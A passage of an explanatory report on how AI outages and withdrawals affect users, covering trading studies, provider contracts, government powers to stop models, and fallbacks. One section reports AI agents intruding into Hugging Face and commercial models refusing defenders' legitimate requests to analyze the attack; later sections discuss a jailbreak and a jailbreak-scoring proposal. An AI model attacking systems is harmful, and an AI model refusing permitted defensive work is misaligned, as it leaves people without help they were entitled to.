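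Two articles from the researchers' university report different figures for the decline. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* gives roughly 10%, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* gives roughly 6%. Either figure is large for a product less than a year old, and with only eight outages, a couple of unusually quiet afternoons could affect the average. But the details fit a real effect. The decline began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It was also larger for companies with fresh news.

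*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) looked only at small private investors and found that their trading volume fell by 5.6% during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. The study covered 2,340 stocks and compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

The market seemed to work better in some ways during ChatGPT outages. Volatility fell by 9%, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 2.5%. The study attributes this to ChatGPT giving many investors similar answers, which leads them to make the same mistakes. During an outage, their mistakes are more varied and partly cancel out. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes related evidence that small investors' trades matched the sentiment an AI found in the news, except during outages.

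On the other hand, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that prices took longer to reflect new information during outages. Both findings could be right, since trading on the same AI summary could both spread news faster and exaggerate its effect. Less activity during a withdrawal is therefore not always a harm. A fall in trading volume shows that people were using ChatGPT, but not that they or anyone else lost money.

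### Four working days without a model

Public records contain little about how individual users cope when access stops. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to give up language models for four working days and keep a diary.

Participants put off some tasks until the study ended and abandoned others. Some accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in unpolished English. They also underestimated how long work would take, and one worked overtime or rearranged her schedule to compensate. But some found that colleagues helped more than a model would have, and several felt the work was more their own.

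Ten volunteers can't show how common any of this is. They also knew the dates in advance, and one said she would not have joined if a programming assignment had been due that week. Users can't opt out of a real withdrawal, so the study probably misses some of the worst disruption.

### When defenders were refused help

During the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, commercial models reportedly refused the defenders' requests for help analyzing the attack, and the defenders completed the analysis with a model they hosted themselves.

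The defenders could not use the models for this task because safeguards refused their requests. This was not a suspension or a withdrawal, since the models were running and the defenders still had access to them. To analyze an attack, a defender may have to give a model the attacker's commands and code, which can resemble preparation for an attack and trigger a safeguard.

For a company choosing a fallback, the result is similar to losing access to the models. A second commercial provider is of little use if its safeguards block the same request. A self-hosted model avoids that problem, provided it is good enough and already set up when the attack begins.

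Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a related problem: a developer restricts a model, and both attackers and defenders look for a substitute. Whichever group finds one faster loses less time. In the main example, Commey assumes that skilled attackers need 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, so the restriction favors the attackers. Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything, because open release also helps less skilled attackers who would otherwise have nothing. Commey also notes that a substitute may be good enough to find software flaws but not to reconstruct an incident. A security team would therefore need to test its fallback on the analysis it expects to do.

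### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measures the effects of a long withdrawal. Wu left out disruptions of more than 24 hours, the trading studies cover outages of a few hours, and Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 estimates cover four working days. In a longer withdrawal, losses could grow as deadlines pass and postponed work piles up, or shrink as people find replacements. The rebound after three days in Wu's data is weak evidence of which would happen, because those traders got the same models back.

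The studies also leave out critical services such as hospitals, emergency lines and power grids. A programmer can release a trading bot on Thursday instead of Monday with some loss, but two answers later in the week don't help a patient who needed an urgent one at night. An average over several days would hide the harm to that patient.

The effects of losing all the major providers at once are the least understood. Cheng told Lee that fear of one tool's outage shutting down the market was "unwarranted because competing tools are available". That is reasonable for one tool, but it assumes that the others keep working. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic, comes closest to studying what happens when they don't. According to LeCompte, it separates outages at a single provider from those affecting several of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between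 March 2023 and November 2025. But it measures how share prices react to news, not whether businesses can keep serving customers.

Existing estimates of users' losses may already reflect switching to other AI tools. The study by He notes that its figures probably understate investors' dependence on AI in general if they switched during ChatGPT's outages. Wu's estimates could be too low for the same reason, since the blockchain does not show which models traders use or whether they switched. Losses should be larger if every major provider is unavailable, but nobody knows by how much.

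## Who may cut off service, and how customers can prepare

Customers usually bear their own losses when a provider cuts off service, because their contracts give the provider broad rights to suspend it with very little liability. Governments can also force a withdrawal, under powers that are newer and less clearly defined. Customers can seldom change the contracts or the government powers, so their protection depends mostly on having another way to do the work.

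### What the contracts allow

The table compares the standard terms of two cloud providers and two model developers: the AWS customer agreement (2026), Google Cloud's terms, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer version of the OpenAI agreement dated December 1, 2025.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Anthropic | OpenAI |
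|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | Security risk, possible liability, suspected fraud, breach, non-payment, insolvency | Policy violation, threat to the service or other customers, suspected intrusion, legal requirement, late payment | Threat to the service, breach, non-payment, legal prohibition, much higher costs, a supplier cutting Anthropic off | Legal requirement, breach, security emergency, non-payment |
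| Notice | AWS can suspend as soon as it gives notice | 24 hours to correct a policy violation, none in urgent cases | "Reasonable efforts" to give written notice | "Reasonable efforts" to warn first, unless OpenAI must act sooner |
| Scope | All or part of the service, for the customer or one of its users | All or part of the service | All or part of the service | "Reasonable efforts" to keep the response to a security emergency narrow |
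| Return of service | No promise in the suspension clause | When the problem is over | "Reasonable efforts" once the cause is gone | "Reasonable efforts" once OpenAI confirms the customer has fixed the problem |
| Fees | Customer owes whatever AWS bills for the period, with no service credits | Customer cannot cancel fees unless the law requires it | No compensation for a suspension | No refund unless the law or the contract requires one |

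Customers can avoid some of these grounds by paying their bills and following the rules. The others matter more for correlated withdrawal because they can apply to every customer at once. For example, a company that loses a supplier can pass the loss on to its own customers. If SpaceX ended Anthropic's rental of the Memphis machines, Anthropic could suspend the customers who depended on those machines and owe them nothing. AWS can likewise end its agreement immediately if a partner stops supplying technology that AWS needs.

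ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's terms to June 17, 2025, a year before the June 2026 shutdown. They let Anthropic suspend service when it reasonably believes the law prohibits it from serving a customer. The June order did not prohibit serving an American company with only American staff, but Anthropic could not tell which companies those were. The same clause also covers cases where serving a customer would become much more expensive, and checking everyone's nationality would surely have made it so. An American customer who sued would therefore probably have had a weak case.

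AWS has an even wider right, because it can end a customer's agreement immediately to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities", and a request need not be binding. A telephone call like the one Anthropic refused on June 12 would be enough. AWS normally promises 12 months' notice before it drops an important feature, but not if it has to respond to an emergency or comply with the law.

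Google's 24-hour period gives customers less protection than it appears to. Google can also suspend immediately for any breach of a separate list of restrictions, which includes violating the same policy, so it can choose which clause to use. ConductAtlas reports that in September Google added a further ground for suspending customers who pay in arrears, which applies if it reasonably sees a risk of non-payment. If many AI start-ups ran short of money in the same month, Google could cut off a lot of them together, including some that had never missed a payment.

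A customer who buys a model through a cloud may have to meet two suppliers' terms. Anthropic had its own contract with businesses that used Claude through Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024), so either company could have had grounds to stop serving them.

All four contracts exclude lost profits and generally cap liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the dental software company pays Anthropic $3,000 a month, and clinics cancel subscriptions worth $200,000 after a two-week suspension. The cap would be $36,000, but the company would most likely get nothing, because the contract excludes lost revenue and Anthropic disclaims all liability for suspensions. OpenAI's terms are a little better for customers because the cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct.

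None of the four suspension clauses gives the customer a right of appeal, though Google will generally explain a suspension on request. Anthropic's contract provides for up to 45 days of negotiation before arbitration, and OpenAI's for 60. That is too slow for a company like Belo, which needed its accounts back the same day and could ask for them only through a web form. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) mentions other users who said they had been submitting that form for months without success.

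### Which governments can stop a model

Few laws deal with stopping an AI system that people are already using. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop a system or be able to stop it. None fully explains how the companies involved should coordinate, what they must preserve, or when service may resume.

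| Power | Who can act, and against whom | Trigger | When service may resume | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | The Commerce Department, against a developer | No published standard for AI models | When the department grants a license or lifts the order | In force, used in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission, against the provider of a general-purpose model | The Commission considers it necessary | Not specified | In force since August 2026, no known use |
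| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | State agencies, against developers and providers | A serious incident | Not specified | In force since March 2026, no known use |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a customer's license, and state or local lawyers can sue to enforce this | The customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made | Not specified | In force since August 2026, no known use |

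The June order was the first known U.S. use of export controls against a particular leading AI model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). Perez notes that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis. Other developers therefore cannot look up what would trigger a similar order, how long it would last or what would end it. Anthropic learned the conditions by negotiating. President Trump's executive order of June 2 does not set these terms either, since it gives nobody the power to halt a model.

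Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking customers in the EU while still serving those elsewhere. Blocking customers by location is much easier than checking their nationality.

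Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to withdrawing their own models if they judge the risks unacceptable. Separately, the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to give the people overseeing them a "stop" button or something similar, but public authorities have no power to use it.

US state laws mostly require AI developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report serious safety incidents, but neither lets officials shut down the model involved after a report. The license rule in California's Transparency Act does cut off access, but only for the customer whose license is revoked.

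Perez argues that governments have too little power to stop AI, though a shutdown like June's may suggest they have too much. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in 972. In 632 of those, someone could have stopped the system if some missing element had been in place, and in 506 of the 632 that element was legal authority rather than technology.

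This is good evidence that the law often lacks a way to stop harmful uses, but weaker evidence about withdrawing a model from thousands of products. Perez had a rule of counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the total. Among agents and other autonomous systems, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases, so more legal power would not have helped much there.

### Proposals for more predictable decisions

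In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and they had no common way to measure it. At the end of that month, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other available tools can do.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
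- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for capability gain, because weaker models gave the same answers, and low for breadth, because it unlocked only routine defensive work. Officials who believed Mythos had unique abilities might have scored the jailbreak higher on both. The framework would not have settled the disagreement, but it would have shown the two sides where they disagreed, which is useful when there are only hours to decide.

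The proposal also does not give a score at which a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic promises only to start deploying protective measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. Capability gain is measured against what is already available, so it can fall without anyone becoming safer. If three developers release equally dangerous models, jailbreaking one adds little to what attackers can already get from the other two.

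The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would specify more fully when the government can act. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, block a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after an incident that meets the bill's definition. Blocking a pattern of use would affect far fewer customers than a shutdown. But Anthropic needed more than two weeks to train and agree on a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique, so officials might still have demanded a shutdown in the meantime.

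Perez found only two proposals that take into account the harm that stopping could cause. One was California's SB 1047, which would have made a developer consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The PAUSE Act, a failed California bill on companion chatbots, included a clear condition for resuming, which the laws in force also lack. If a user seemed to be in crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop talking to that user until a human moderator reviewed the case and decided what to do.

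Dario Amodei's proposals deal mainly with models that are still in development. In September he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies and for agreed checkpoints as models become more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Finding a danger during development is far less disruptive than finding it after customers have built products on the model. But these measures leave open who could stop a model already in use and what evidence they would need.

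David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their advantage. The objection has some merit, because outside testing and a long wait burden a small developer proportionally more than Anthropic. If small developers gave up, customers would also have fewer alternatives when a large one withdrew service. But a small developer would be even less able than Anthropic to handle an unpublished order that arrives on a Friday afternoon.

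Better records of customers' identities could make some withdrawals narrower. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals to make cloud providers verify the identity of customers who buy computing power for advanced AI. Such checks suit a few large customers with long training jobs. Checking who is behind API requests would be much harder, because they are far more numerous and often come from other programs.

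### What banks and their suppliers must do

Financial regulators have gone further than most in making companies plan for losing a technology supplier. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, and have a tested plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. The law defines technology services broadly enough to include a model that a bank uses through an API.

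DORA also lets European supervisors designate certain suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. A bank that used Claude still had to plan for losing it, but supervisors had no direct oversight of Anthropic. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier until the supplier deals with a risk. Doing this to a large cloud provider would itself cause a correlated withdrawal, which the rule is meant to protect banks from.

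In the UK, banks must decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate and show that they can stay within that limit. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier has to test its resilience, plan for incidents and report serious ones. The definition does not exclude model developers, but the Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

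None of these rules would have kept Fable 5 running in London or Frankfurt, because they require only preparation, and a British or European regulator cannot exempt an American company from a US order.

### Which fallback helps in which case

The right precaution depends on why access disappeared. The table assumes that the customer has set up the fallback in advance.

| What happens | Same model through another cloud | Older model from the same developer | Another developer's model | Self-hosted model | Manual procedure |
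|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data center or cloud fails | Helps if it runs elsewhere | Helps if it runs elsewhere | Helps if it runs elsewhere | Helps | Helps |
| A government stops one model | No help | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A developer stops serving everything | No help | No help | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A developer closes the customer's account | Uncertain | No help | Helps | Helps | Helps |
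| Displaced users overload other services | Uncertain | Uncertain | May fail | Helps | Helps |
| Providers imitate one another or agree to act together | No help if the developer withdraws the model | Depends on what they withdraw | May fail | Helps | Helps |

Suppose the dental software company had bought Fable 5 through both Amazon and Google in June, and its software switched to Google whenever Amazon failed. When Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access on the evening of June 12, patients' messages would have begun to fail. The software would have switched to Google and requested the same model, which Anthropic had withdrawn there too, so the assistant would have stayed down despite the second contract. Patients would have got answers if the Google account had been set to use Opus 4.8 instead. A customer with only an Amazon account would also have got answers by switching to Opus 4.8 there.

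A second cloud is still worth having for ordinary failures. If each cloud is down on 1% of days, independently of the other, and the developer has withdrawn the model on 0.1% of days, then adding a second cloud cuts the days without access from about 1.1% to about 0.11%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the withdrawal of the model, which a third or fourth cloud would not reduce.

An older model from the same developer is the easiest fallback to set up, since it uses the same account and usually needs few changes. This fallback was enough in June, but it would not have been if Amazon, Google and Microsoft had followed Pete Hegseth's February post literally, or if Anthropic had suspended the customer's whole account, as it did with Belo.

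Using a second developer's model as a backup covers those cases but takes more work. The two models may respond differently to the same instructions, so the company has to test both. The company also needs a high enough rate limit on the backup account. If its assistant sends 1,000 requests a minute and the little-used backup account allows 100, nine out of ten requests will fail. Sending some ordinary traffic to the backup every day would reveal the problem before an emergency, and might help the company get a higher limit.

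Greenberg Traurig gives companies further advice that applies to any switch between models. They should find every tool that calls the affected model, even indirectly, and check the model names and fallback rules in their settings. Otherwise a program might keep sending requests to a model that the company is no longer allowed to use. They should also check that their promises to customers and their data-handling rules allow the substitute, and record when they switched. A clinic's software supplier would do better to settle these questions before it loses access to a model.

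Booking appointments is a fairly simple task, so a small open-weight model that the company hosts itself might be enough. But if the company runs the model on rented machines, it is still subject to its cloud provider's suspension clause. If it waits until a crisis to rent the machines, it may also have to compete for them with everyone else who has lost the same service.

Switching models does not complete work that an agent has left half done. Perez points out that when a model stops, the program using it can keep running, and instructions already issued may still take effect. Suppose a booking agent charges a patient's deposit, and the model becomes unavailable before the agent reserves the appointment. If the fallback starts over, it may charge the patient twice. The company needs a record of each completed step, stored outside the model, so that another model or a person can continue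 from there.

A manual procedure is the only fallback in the table that needs no AI, but people work slowly. If a clinic's assistant answers 200 messages a day and a receptionist needs three minutes for each, replacing it takes ten hours a day. If 30 of the messages are urgent, the receptionist can answer those in an hour and a half and leave the rest until the next day. The clinic would need a simple way to identify urgent messages, such as a separate telephone number, because it may have relied on the model to sort them.
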